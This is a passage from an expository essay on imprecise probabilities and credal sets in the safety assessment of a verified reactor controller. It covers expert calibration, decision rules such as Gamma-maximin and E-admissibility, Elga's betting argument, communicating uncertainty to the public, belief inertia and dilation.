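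A statistical test makes the comparison fairer. If the assessor had said 0.05 for each of the 40 controllers, five or more errors would be surprising, with a probability just under 5%. Under the interval, only eight or more would be surprising, and no number of errors could refute an interval from 0 to 1. The single number is therefore somewhat easier to refute than the first interval, but refuting either would require dozens of comparable systems and reviewers who find every error.

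Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration so that such an empty forecast can fail. They imagine that the forecaster must insure the decision-maker's losses at a price based on the forecast. If an explosion would cost $1 billion and the assessor's upper probability for the coming year is 1 in 10,000, she would charge $100,000. Her forecasts are calibrated if the average claim equals the average premium in the worst case that the model of the data allows. An interval from 0 to 1 fails because it implies a premium of $1 billion, which is far too high, but it passes a weaker test that requires only that premiums cover the claims. For intervals, unlike single probabilities, the forecast with the best score can fail even this weaker test.

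Existing records can also be evidence against an interval. All three research systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had at least one error. If an assessor had given each system the interval we invented for the reactor, 0.02 to 0.3001, and errors in the systems were independent, the chance of finding errors in all three would have been at most 2.7%. The result would then be fairly strong evidence against her upper bound. She could still say that an industrial controller is different, and nobody could refute her without a record of industrial controllers.

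### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Researchers have mostly tested experts' ranges on quantities that someone can measure. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make the clay beneath it fail. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges contained it.

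Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that should contain the true answer 98% of the time. Around 40% of the true answers fell outside the ranges. Feedback cut that share by nearly half in later groups, but it was still about ten times the intended 2%.

These hit rates do not transfer directly to a verified controller. The engineers' ranges had a stated confidence level, and somebody could measure the height at which the clay failed. An interval of 0.01 to 0.1 for a specification error usually has no confidence level, and nobody can observe the probability it describes. People's tendency to make their ranges too narrow probably does carry over, and assessors of critical software get very little of the feedback that might correct it. An upper bound that rests on judgement alone is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless the assessor has a reason to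 exaggerate.

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) is closer to the controller case, because experts gave imprecise probabilities for a medical expert system. But the evaluation converted these to single numbers before calculating Brier scores, so it did not test whether the ranges had the right width. The paper also warns that the probabilities for a disease may score badly simply because its symptoms are not clear-cut, so experts have to give many values near 0.5.

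### Who benefits from a wide interval?

People can also choose a width that suits them. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that someone who posts separate buying and selling prices can pretend to be less certain than she is, and her prices will still be coherent. She may get better trades by offering to buy for less than the most she would pay and to sell for more than the least she would accept.

Schervish and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which the trader already knows the outcome. Suppose the assessor must post a single price for a ticket that pays $1 if the controller fails, and the trader chooses whether to buy or sell. Any price between 0 and $1 guarantees her a loss. If she thinks failure has a probability of 5%, she does best to post a price of zero, which loses money only if the controller fails. If she can post two prices, she can avoid any loss by offering to buy at zero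 and sell at $1. Because she fears a better-informed opponent, her single price looks like certainty that the controller will work, and her interval looks like complete ignorance.

Licensing creates similar temptations. A developer may prefer to lower the bottom of the interval from 0.01 to 0, which looks modest and suggests that the product may be perfect. An assessor who would be blamed for an accident may prefer to raise the top from 0.1 to 0.3. Together they could make the interval more than three times as wide without any new evidence, and later results would almost never show that either had exaggerated. A developer can also manipulate a single number, reporting 0.02 instead of 0.05, with as little risk of being found out.

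A regulator can remove the developer's temptation by basing the decision only on the upper bound. The assessor's temptation is harder to remove, but her caution can mean thousands of extra tests for the developer, who would then have good reason to challenge it. The regulator can help by making the assessor publish the judgements behind her bounds. She would then have to put any exaggeration into a specific claim, such as how often a specification error would cause a failure, and the developer could dispute that claim.

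### Developers who game the rules

Credal sets also appear in a result about regulating companies that hide what they know. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator who can observe an AI system's outputs but not its internal workings. Each company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which limits what it can charge based on how its system performs on a sample of cases. The regulator wants every rule-breaking company to expect a loss under every licence, and every compliant company to expect a profit under at least one.

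They prove that such a set of licences exists exactly when the distributions of test results from rule-breaking systems form a closed, convex credal set. This requires any random mixture of two rule-breaking systems to count as rule-breaking too.

Suppose an AI system that monitors chemical plants must miss fewer than 10% of leaks and fewer than 10% of pressure faults. One system misses 2% of leaks and 16% of pressure faults, and another does the reverse, so both break the rules. A company that chooses between them at random for each case will miss 9% of each and comply. But under any licence, the company's expected income is an average of what it would earn with each system alone, so if neither system would recover the entry fee, the mixture won't either. The regulator therefore has to exclude a company that follows the rules or admit one that breaks them.

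Checklists often have this flaw, because a system breaks the rules if it fails any item, and the set of such systems is rarely convex. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing systems as a failure, but this will drive out some companies that comply. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues describe mixing as a way to get around the rules without improving the models. That seems a little harsh in the monitoring example, since the plants would miss only 9% of each kind of fault. If 9% is unacceptable when it comes from a mixture, the regulator probably wrote the wrong requirement.

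The credal set in this theorem describes which systems break the rules, not what anyone believes, so the result does not show that intervals report doubt more honestly. The result also depends on evidence that differs between good and bad systems. If a controller with a hidden specification error gives the same test results as one without, no choice of licences can separate them.

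## Whether an interval can guide decisions and inform readers

A regulator who receives an interval for the controller still has to grant or refuse the licence. With a single probability, the standard method is to calculate the average result of each option and choose the option with the best average. A credal set gives a separate average for each of its distributions, so the best option may depend on which distribution is used.

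### Rules for choosing with a credal set

Suppose a company is considering installing the verified controller at ten similar plants. This would save $1 million but might cause an accident that costs $100 million. The assessor puts the probability of an accident, p, between 0.001 and 0.03. In millions of dollars, installing the controller has an expected value of 1 − 100p, and refusing it has a value of zero. The expected value of installing is therefore between −2 and 0.9, and the company breaks even if p is 0.01.

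A third option is to install the controller at only three plants. This brings 30% of the saving and 30% of the accident risk, but running two kinds of controller costs an extra $100,000. Its expected value is 0.3(1 − 100p) − 0.1, or 0.2 − 30p, if we ignore anything the company might learn from the trial.

| Rule | What it permits | Choice between installing and refusing | Choice with the third option |
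|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | The option with the best worst-case expected value | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maximality | Any option that no single rival beats under every distribution | Either | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one distribution | Either | Install everywhere or refuse |
| Arithmetic midpoint (p = 0.0155) | The option with the best expected value at that p | Refuse | Refuse |
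| Geometric midpoint (p ≈ 0.0055) | The option with the best expected value at that p | Install | Install everywhere |

The first three rules are the main ones in the literature. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three agree with the standard method when the set contains only one distribution.

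The arithmetic midpoint is halfway along an ordinary scale, and the geometric midpoint is halfway along a scale of powers of ten. They disagree for the same reason the principle of indifference gave conflicting answers. Someone who reduces the interval to a single number to make a decision has to make a choice the interval was meant to avoid.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. They differ on the trial at three plants. If p is below 0.01, installing everywhere is better than the trial, and if p is 0.01 or more, refusing is better. E-admissibility therefore excludes the trial, because it is never the best option. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better over the whole interval. This counts against maximality, since the company could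 do better than the trial by choosing at random between the other two options. A 30% chance of installing everywhere and a 70% chance of refusing would have an expected value of 0.3 − 30p, which is $100,000 more than the trial's whatever p is. Troffaes makes the same objection with a different example.

Gamma-maximin always leads to a decision (apart from ties), but it can choose an option that is not best under any distribution in the set. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. The options include a bet that pays 4 on heads, a bet that pays 4 on tails, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a guaranteed payment of 2.35. Gamma-maximin selects the guaranteed payment. But the third bet has a higher expected value than the payment when the probability of heads is near one half, and otherwise one of the first two bets does. At every probability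 in the interval, some bet therefore beats the guaranteed payment, though no single bet does so throughout.

As the set shrinks, the permissive rules, maximality and E-admissibility, allow fewer options, so a reader can see how much the evidence has settled. Gamma-maximin usually gives one answer even when the interval runs from 0 to 1, so its answer shows less about the evidence. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026), the value of gathering more evidence also depends on which rule the decision-maker will use.

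None of these rules is especially cautious about disasters. If the company knew that p was exactly 0.009, all of them would recommend installing the controller, because the average gain would be $100,000. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) criticizes them for this reason. They protect against not knowing the probability but may still allow a severe risk whose probability is known. An owner who could not survive a loss of $100 million needs to include that in the value of the outcome or set a separate limit on the risk.

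Refusing is also not always the safe choice. The example assumes that the current controllers have a known value of zero. If they might be faulty too, with an extra accident probability of up to 0.04, refusing could cost up to $4 million on average. Gamma-maximin would then favour the new controller, whose worst case is a loss of $2 million. A regulator who asks for an upper bound only on the new system will tend to keep old systems running, whether or not they are safer.

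### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with intervals is acceptable. Let H be a claim such as "the controller's specification contains an error", and suppose an assessor's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone tells her about two bets, then offers them one straight after the other.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

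She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and learns nothing about H between the bets. If she accepts both, she is certain to gain $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

Someone with a single probability p never refuses both bets. To her, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. She wants Bet A if p is below 0.6 and Bet B if p is above 0.4, so she always wants at least one of them. For the assessor with the interval, however, Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B is worth between −$7.50 and $10, so maximality and E-admissibility let her refuse Bet A and then Bet B. Levi, who developed E-admissibility, accepted this consequence. He thought a rational person had no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions.

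Elga considers several ways to prevent the double refusal. The assessor could act on the midpoint of her interval, 0.45, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would have to be worth exactly $45 to her. If her evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it would be odd for it to support an exact price. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) raises the same worry, asking in what sense a belief is imprecise if the person always acts on one number.

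Another suggestion is that her interval narrows when she acts. Refusing Bet A would commit her to a probability of at least 0.6, which would make Bet B attractive. But refusing a bet gives her no evidence about whether the specification contains an error, so it should not change her opinion.

She might instead plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga replies by comparing two people who have the same beliefs and care only about money. One has just refused Bet A, and the other has only ever been offered Bet B. Both now face the same choice with the same possible gains and losses, so Elga thinks rationality can't require one to accept Bet B and leave the other free to refuse it.

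### Replies to the argument

An assessor who uses Gamma-maximin can avoid the problem by thinking ahead. If she has accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees her $5, while refusing it leaves her with a worst-case expected loss of $5, so she will accept it. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too, because its worst-case expected loss is $7.50. Her first decision is therefore between a guaranteed $5 and nothing, so she accepts both bets.

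Elga acknowledged this exception in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting it to Teddy Seidenfeld and to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He added that the rule has other surprising consequences, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, explains that this works only if the assessor is certain that she will choose rationally next time, remember her first choice, and keep the same beliefs about H. Under these conditions, gamma-maximin never lets her refuse both bets, but E-admissibility and maximality still do. The argument therefore counts against permissive ways of using intervals rather than against all intervals.

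*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends intervals more generally by arguing that Elga assumes principles of rationality that are too strong. According to *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley, 2018), Bradley and Steele think a theory is unacceptable if it obliges people to choose a sure loss, but not if it merely permits them to. This position is consistent but offers little help to someone who wants a decision rule to stop her from making foreseeable mistakes.

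Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the reply based on thinking ahead. Suppose someone offers to sell you, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a New Year's Day several years from now. You might buy it on a whim, but you could easily have refused. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of people with imprecise beliefs. If so, the assessor can't predict what she will do about Bet B, and she can't treat her first decision as a choice between $5 and nothing.

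The objection also creates a problem for Elga. If rational people have precise probabilities and therefore stable betting behaviour, nearly everyone is irrational about everyday questions like the weather. Calling this a failure to meet an ideal standard does not explain why ordinary people, who fall short of the standard all the time, would still see that they should not refuse both bets.

*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) first finds a permissive rule that escapes the original argument, then repairs the argument. Under this rule, the assessor looks for a first choice that leads to an acceptable result whatever she decides later. Refusing Bet A is risky because she might then refuse Bet B too. Accepting Bet A is safe because she will end up with either both bets or Bet A alone, and each of these is best under some distribution in her set. She therefore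 accepts Bet A, and can then decide on Bet B without considering her earlier choice.

The repaired argument uses a game show with two rounds. The contestant opens one of three doors in the first round and one of three others in the second, and the prizes depend on whether some claim q is true. The contestant has no idea whether q is true, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1. These are the total winnings in dollars, first if q is true and then if it is false.

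| | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 first | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
| Door 2 first | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 first | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

In the second round, each door is best under some probability of q, so a permissive rule allows all three. Every first choice can then lead to a bad combination, so looking ahead no longer protects the contestant. Opening doors 1 and 5, or doors 3 and 5, pays less than opening doors 2 and 6 whether or not q is true. Opening doors 2 and 4 always pays less than opening doors 1 and 6. Gamma-maximin still works. A contestant who follows it, and knows she will keep following it, opens door 3 and then door 6, which guarantees her at least $9.

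Bradley tests three permissive or partly permissive rules, including Sud's, on a two-stage version of Ellsberg's urn. All three escape Elga's original argument, but none permits a strict preference for known odds in both choices, a pattern that intervals were supposed to explain. Gamma-maximin escapes the argument and permits this preference, but Bradley is still dissatisfied with it because it ranks every pair of options, which leaves no room to suspend judgement.

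### A regulator with a fixed rule

That complaint matters less for a regulator, who can't suspend judgement about a licence for ever. Suppose the regulator announces that it will license a controller only if the upper probability of an accident is at most 0.01. Given the company's costs and benefits, this rule is equivalent to gamma-maximin. Anyone who knows the assessor's upper bound can predict the decision, so the instability Mahtani describes does not arise. Mahtani allows for this kind of exception in a note about people who adopt a fixed policy for cases their evidence leaves open.

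Elga's argument is therefore not a good reason for such a regulator to demand single probabilities. The conditions it assumes are also unusual in licensing, where decisions may be years apart and new evidence arrives in between. But the argument shows what can go wrong when someone applies a cautious rule to each decision separately.

For example, suppose nobody knows whether the pressure in a new type of reactor will rise suddenly or slowly. One controller fails only if the rise is sudden, and another fails only if it is slow. Each has a high upper probability of failure, so a regulator who considers the two applications separately will refuse both. Yet if either controller can shut down the reactor on its own, a plant with both is safe however the pressure rises. The regulator can avoid this mistake by assessing the protection of the whole plant, as the regulators did at Sizewell B. The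 regulator should also keep the full credal set, because the two upper probabilities alone don't show that the controllers fail in opposite circumstances.

A permissive rule is more useful to an adviser. An assessor who reports that both installing and refusing are E-admissible tells the regulator that the evidence doesn't settle the question and that the decision depends on how cautious the regulator wants to be. The regulator couldn't learn this from a single midpoint.

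### Higher stakes and wider sets

Even with a fixed decision rule, an assessor must still choose a credal set. She can nearly always feel more confident in her interval by widening it, but a wider interval makes gamma-maximin more cautious. In 1982, the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested grading the distributions by reliability and considering the worst case only among those that are reliable enough.

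Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) makes the required level of confidence depend on the stakes. In his theory, a person has a series of nested credal sets instead of one. The smallest contains the distributions she would use if she needed little confidence in her judgement, and each larger set represents a judgement she holds with more confidence. A separate function, which reflects how cautious she is, assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes. She then applies a rule such as gamma-maximin to the set assigned to the stakes she faces.

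Suppose the assessor gives three intervals for the probability that the controller causes an accident.

| Confidence in the interval | Interval | Worst-case value of installing, per $1 of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.004 to 0.008 | $0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.002 to 0.015 | −$0.50 |
| High | 0.001 to 0.03 | −$2.00 |

A laboratory wants to use the controller on a small test rig, where it would save $1,000 and an accident would cost $100,000. The ratio of cost to benefit is the same as for the ten plants, so anyone with a single probability or a single credal set would have to make the same decision in both cases. Under Hill's theory, the laboratory might need only low confidence and install the controller, while the company needs high confidence and rejects it.

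This matches how people behave, and it divides the work sensibly. The assessor reports what the evidence supports at each level of confidence, and the regulator decides how much confidence to require when the risk is an explosion. It would also have revealed that no level of confidence was stated at Sizewell B. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill argued in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision* (2017) that the theory suits the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which state both how probable a finding is and how confident the authors are.

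The theory has a weakness similar to the one Elga exposed. If a thousand laboratories each want the controller for a test rig, a regulator who considers them one at a time might use the narrow interval and approve them all. But a specification error would be present in every copy, and together the rigs have the same total saving and possible loss as the ten plants, for which the regulator used the wide interval and refused. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance which installations to treat as a single decision. For software, it makes sense to group all the copies that could share a fault.

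Hill's confidence levels are also only a ranking, so two assessors can both call an interval "high confidence" and mean different things. Experts tend to make their ranges too narrow, so even the widest interval may not be wide enough.

### How readers respond to ranges

Even a well-chosen interval is of little use if readers misunderstand it. Much of the research on this concerns the IPCC, which defines phrases such as "very likely" numerically, in this case as a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind.

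The volunteers' estimates were too close to 50%. When the sentences gave the numerical range next to the phrase, their answers were closer to the official meanings, they agreed with one another more, and they distinguished more clearly between the phrases. The improvement did not depend on their political or environmental views.

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). Readers again gave estimates too close to 50%, and adding the ranges again helped, with similar patterns in every sample. This is strong evidence against using words alone. But the experiments compared phrases with and without ranges, so they do not show that a range is better than a single number.

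Another worry is that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust the source less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 participants. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the figure was uncertain. One experiment took place on the BBC News website.

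People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Giving a range therefore seems to lower trust in the source less than vaguely warning that the true figure could be higher or lower.

Later studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found much the same. John Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty Around Statistics, on Public Trust*, ran an international experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a range with a COVID-19 statistic may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but did not affect trust in the source.

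False certainty can do more damage than admitted uncertainty if the facts turn out differently. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic*, showed 328 British adults either a certain-sounding or an uncertain-sounding announcement about a vaccine, then gave everyone information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain version. For a regulator, this is perhaps the best practical argument for publishing a range, since a verified controller described as having "no faults" may later turn out to have one.

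These results apply only partly to the controller. The ranges in the trust experiments mostly surrounded a best estimate of something that people can measure, such as unemployment. An interval of 0.001 to 0.03 for the probability of an accident has no best estimate, and readers may supply their own. Many will probably choose the arithmetic midpoint, which in the deployment example leads to the opposite decision from the geometric midpoint. The experiments measured understanding and trust, not whether people who read ranges make better decisions about rare disasters.

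### Approximate probabilities at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks from food, accepts probability ranges as official answers. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) asks experts to express their overall uncertainty as a probability where they can. If they can't settle on an exact figure, they may give an approximate probability, either a range such as 66% to 90% or a bound such as "more than 95%".

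The guidance supplies a standard scale that pairs phrases with ranges. "Likely" means 66% to 90%, for instance, and "extremely unlikely" means 1% to 5%. Experts can choose other ranges if these fit their judgement better. That option matters for safety-critical systems because the lowest category, "almost impossible", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so a controller that fails on 1 demand in 200 would belong in the same category as one that fails on 1 in a million.

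EFSA regards these probabilities as expert judgements, and its use of the word "approximate" suggests that it sees a range as a rough statement of a probability. Levi would have objected that there may be no exact probability for the range to approximate. An official body can accept ranges without settling this dispute. The guidance also recommends a simple way to combine bounds without assuming independence, much like adding the upper bounds for proof, specification and model error.

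Experts who can't include a source of uncertainty in their probability must describe it and state that their conclusion depends on an assumption about it. An assessor of the controller could do the same by reporting that the probability of an accident is at most 0.01, provided that the pipe to the pressure sensor is clear. The regulator would then know that the figure does not cover a blocked pipe, and could require a second sensor before granting the licence.

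## Whether an interval is only a vaguer number

An upper bound of 0.01 is useful because it rules out most of the range from 0 to 1. Many defensible intervals are far wider, and critics suspect that these are only a complicated way of admitting ignorance. For software tests, at least, we can measure how much less useful the extra width makes an interval and see where that width comes from.

### The price of a cautious set

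Salako and Muhammad set out the calculation for an assessor who divides the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into ranges and states only how probable each range is. These probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, define a credal set. After r failures and k successes, she wants the lower probability that the next m demands all succeed. Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst distribution puts each range's probability at a single point, so a computer looks for the points x₁ to xₙ that minimize

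Σ pᵢ xᵢ^r (1 − xᵢ)^(k+m) / Σ pᵢ xᵢ^r (1 − xᵢ)^k.

The denominator is the probability of the test record, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by m more successes. If there were no failures, one value of the pfd is the most dangerous, and in the answer each range's probability lies as close to that value as the range allows.

For a claim about 46 future demands, this formula gave the earlier total of 46,861 successful tests, compared with 4,602 under the uniform prior. The credal set matched the uniform prior on three ranges, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The worst distribution in the set puts 99.99% of the probability at a pfd of about 1 in 4,200. The uniform prior spreads the same 99.99% from 1 in 10,000 to 1, and the first few hundred tests eliminate most of that range.

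The interval does, however, give information that the 1% from the uniform prior does not. Before any tests, the set allows the probability of a failure in the next 46 demands to be anything from 0.5% to 99.99%. After 4,602 successes, the range is about 1 in 22,000 to 6.6%. This shows that the tests ruled out a very unreliable controller, and that the drop from 6.6% to 1% came from the shape of the prior.

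The gap remains if the controller fails during testing. This table gives the total number of demands needed for the same claim.

| Failures seen | Uniform prior | Credal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The cautious totals also depend on which beliefs the assessor states. If she moves the second boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, she needs only 39,294 successes without a failure. If she moves it to 1 in 100,000, she needs 40,440. All three sets contain the uniform prior, and nothing about the controller favours one of them.

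### When one failure is fatal

Suppose the assessor uses only two ranges, with a single boundary at 1 in a million. After a failure, the worst distribution puts the lower range's probability at a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. Only the upper range is left, and her statements allow its pfd to be arbitrarily close to 1. The lower probability that the next 46 demands succeed is therefore zero, even if the controller has worked a million times since the failure. If she also states a probability of fault-freeness, she needs three further ranges to avoid this, because the failure rules out both the fault-free case and the lowest range.

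With three ranges, the bound can recover, but never above (1 − y₂)^m, where y₂ is the second boundary. If y₂ is 1 in 1,000, the lower probability of surviving 46 demands is at most 95.5%. To reach 99% after a failure, she needs y₂ to be below about 1 in 4,600.

Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find a bound of zero too conservative, and call that reaction "misguided". The method can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and the test record allow, so a bound of zero means she has given no reason to exclude a terrible controller. To avoid a zero, she needs evidence from before the tests that the software is very reliable, though not necessarily perfect.

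This is a good reply for the assessor. After a million successes nobody thinks that the controller nearly always fails, so she must have left out some belief she holds, and the zero is a reason to look for it. But a regulator who receives only the interval from 0 to 1 could easily mistake it for an assessment of the controller.

### Beliefs that never move

Some sets are so wide that no evidence can narrow them. Suppose nobody has checked the controller's specification, and the assessor lets the probability of an error be anything between 0 and 1. A thorough review then finds nothing, which is 20 times as probable if the specification is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, this result divides the odds of an error by 20. A prior of 0.5 falls to about 0.05, but a prior of 20/21 falls only to 0.5, and a prior of 0.999 falls to 0.98. The interval is still 0 to 1, because for every number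 between 0 and 1, some prior in the set falls to that number.

Philosophers call this belief inertia. An assessor who puts an upper bound of 1 on the probability of an unchecked error cannot lower it by updating, however good the later review is, unless she first excludes some of the priors.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses James Joyce's example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the credal set contains every prior, then even after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss can still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Joyce accepts this, arguing that if you know nothing about the coin, you also know nothing about how the tosses should change your mind.

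Restricting the initial interval is not enough to restore learning. Suppose the assessor admits only priors whose mean pfd lies between 0.001 and 0.1. One of them has a mean of 0.06 and the weight of 23,010 earlier tests, so 4,602 successes lower its mean only to 0.05. Vallinder proves that for every value inside the initial interval, whatever the evidence, some prior has enough weight to keep the updated mean at that value. The tests can therefore extend the interval downwards but never reduce its upper end. An assessor who held any one of these priors alone would eventually learn from the tests, but the set always contains others whose means have barely changed.

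The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this by fixing s, the weight of its priors. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains that someone who uses the model is completely ignorant about the next outcome but not about the underlying chances. With s = 2, the controller's upper probability of failure after its 4,602 successes was 1 in 2,300.

But that bound also requires perfect observation. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove that the model's upper probability of an outcome falls below 1 only if the data include a result that this outcome could never have produced. In their example, the model learns nothing about how common a disease is from a medical test with a small, known error rate. The same problem arises for the controller if its test rig has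 a one-in-a-million chance of recording a failure as a success. A controller that always fails could then have produced the whole record, though this is extremely unlikely, so the upper probability of failure stays at 1.

With a uniform prior, the same tiny error rate would hardly change the answer. The Dirichlet model is so sensitive because it includes priors that put almost all their probability on the controller always failing. This is a serious objection to using the model for real test records, since no test rig is perfect.

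### What the remedies assume

Peter Walley was not troubled by inertia, because he regarded the set of all priors as a trivial model of complete ignorance and recommended sets that exclude at least some priors. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further, denying that total ignorance is ever a legitimate state of belief. This seems right for a verified controller, because an assessor who has seen a proof succeed knows something. Conservative Bayesian inference relies on such knowledge, but the worst-case probability of fault-freeness hardly changed in the earlier examples, which is a mild form of inertia.

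Another remedy discards any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability. If the assessor drops those that gave the 4,602 successes less than a 1% chance, her upper probability of failure on the next demand becomes 0.001, the same as the upper end of the 99% confidence interval. But the result depends on how she divides the evidence. The bound is 0.002 if she applies the rule after each half of the tests, and 0.99 if she applies it after every test. Vallinder adds that the order of the evidence can also matter, and that the rule may discard every prior.

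A third approach keeps all the priors but ranks or weights them, as Brian Hill does with nested sets. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the full interval is unchanged, but a person can be much more confident in the part near 0.5. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) develops a similar idea. This approach requires an additional scale of confidence, and if the weights are numbers, Carr's objection applies because the weighted probabilities can be averaged into a single probability.

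*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for people who adopted sets so that their beliefs would reflect only the evidence. Every escape from inertia seems to add something not in the evidence. Vallinder suggests accepting this and arguing only that a set goes beyond the evidence less than a single prior does. Bradley (2022) argues more optimistically, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. Vallinder's modest position is enough for engineering, because the assessor can publish her assumptions and a regulator can challenge them.

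### Evidence that widens the interval

Sometimes an interval gets wider whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, use an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's best boxer is about to fight the world's best wrestler, and you have no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin, so the probability of heads is 0.5. A witness then tells you that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won.

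Let b be the probability that the boxer wins, and suppose that the fight and the toss are independent. The results match with probability 0.5b + 0.5(1 − b), which is 0.5 whatever b is. The probability of heads, given a match, is therefore

0.5b / 0.5 = b.

Since b can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. If the witness had reported a mismatch, the probability would have been 1 − b, which has the same range. So even before the witness spoke, you were certain to lose your precise 0.5.

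A diagnostic can have the same effect. Suppose 5% of a batch of pressure sensors are faulty, and the plant owns one of them. A light on the sensor always distinguishes faulty units from working ones, but the manual is missing and nobody knows whether red or green means a fault. If q is the probability that red means a fault, the probability that a sensor with a red light is faulty is

0.05q / [0.05q + 0.95(1 − q)].

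If q can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the original 5% becomes an interval from 0% to 100%, and a green light has the same effect. If the engineers can narrow q to between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval is only 3.4% to 7.3%.

Roger White argued that this is irrational, because if you know that your probability will be 0 to 1 whatever colour you see, it should be 0 to 1 already. Bradley replies that the intervals for red and green look alike but come from different sets. A distribution that makes a fault very probable after a red light makes it very improbable after a green one, and for each distribution the two probabilities still average to 5%. The colour is also relevant evidence unless q is exactly 0.5. Ten engineers with different opinions about q would all start at 5% and then, without any of them reasoning badly, disagree about how probable a fault is after a red light.

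Dilation also occurs outside sets of probabilities. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories allows people to rationally become less opinionated as they gather evidence. Partly because the usual updating rule permits dilation, *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores other ways of updating that can narrow an interval whatever the evidence turns out to be.

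Gong and Meng attribute the problem to a relationship missing from the model, and doubt that any automatic rule can supply it. For example, if the model assumes nothing about how the fight and the toss are related, Dempster's rule keeps the coin's probability of heads at 0.5 after the witness's report. But it also changes the boxer's chance of winning from "anything between 0 and 1" to exactly 0.5, as if the coin toss were evidence about the fight.

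I find dilation reasonable as a description of what the assessor knows, since she can't interpret the red light until she finds the manual, but it makes decisions awkward. An owner who accepts an upper probability of 10% would install the sensor without looking at the light and reject it after seeing either colour, so the owner would do better not to look. A precise Bayesian never has this problem, because free information cannot lower her expected result. The owner can avoid it by choosing a policy before looking, since a policy of installing the sensor whatever the colour has exactly a 5% chance of installing a faulty one.

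### When more successes lower confidence

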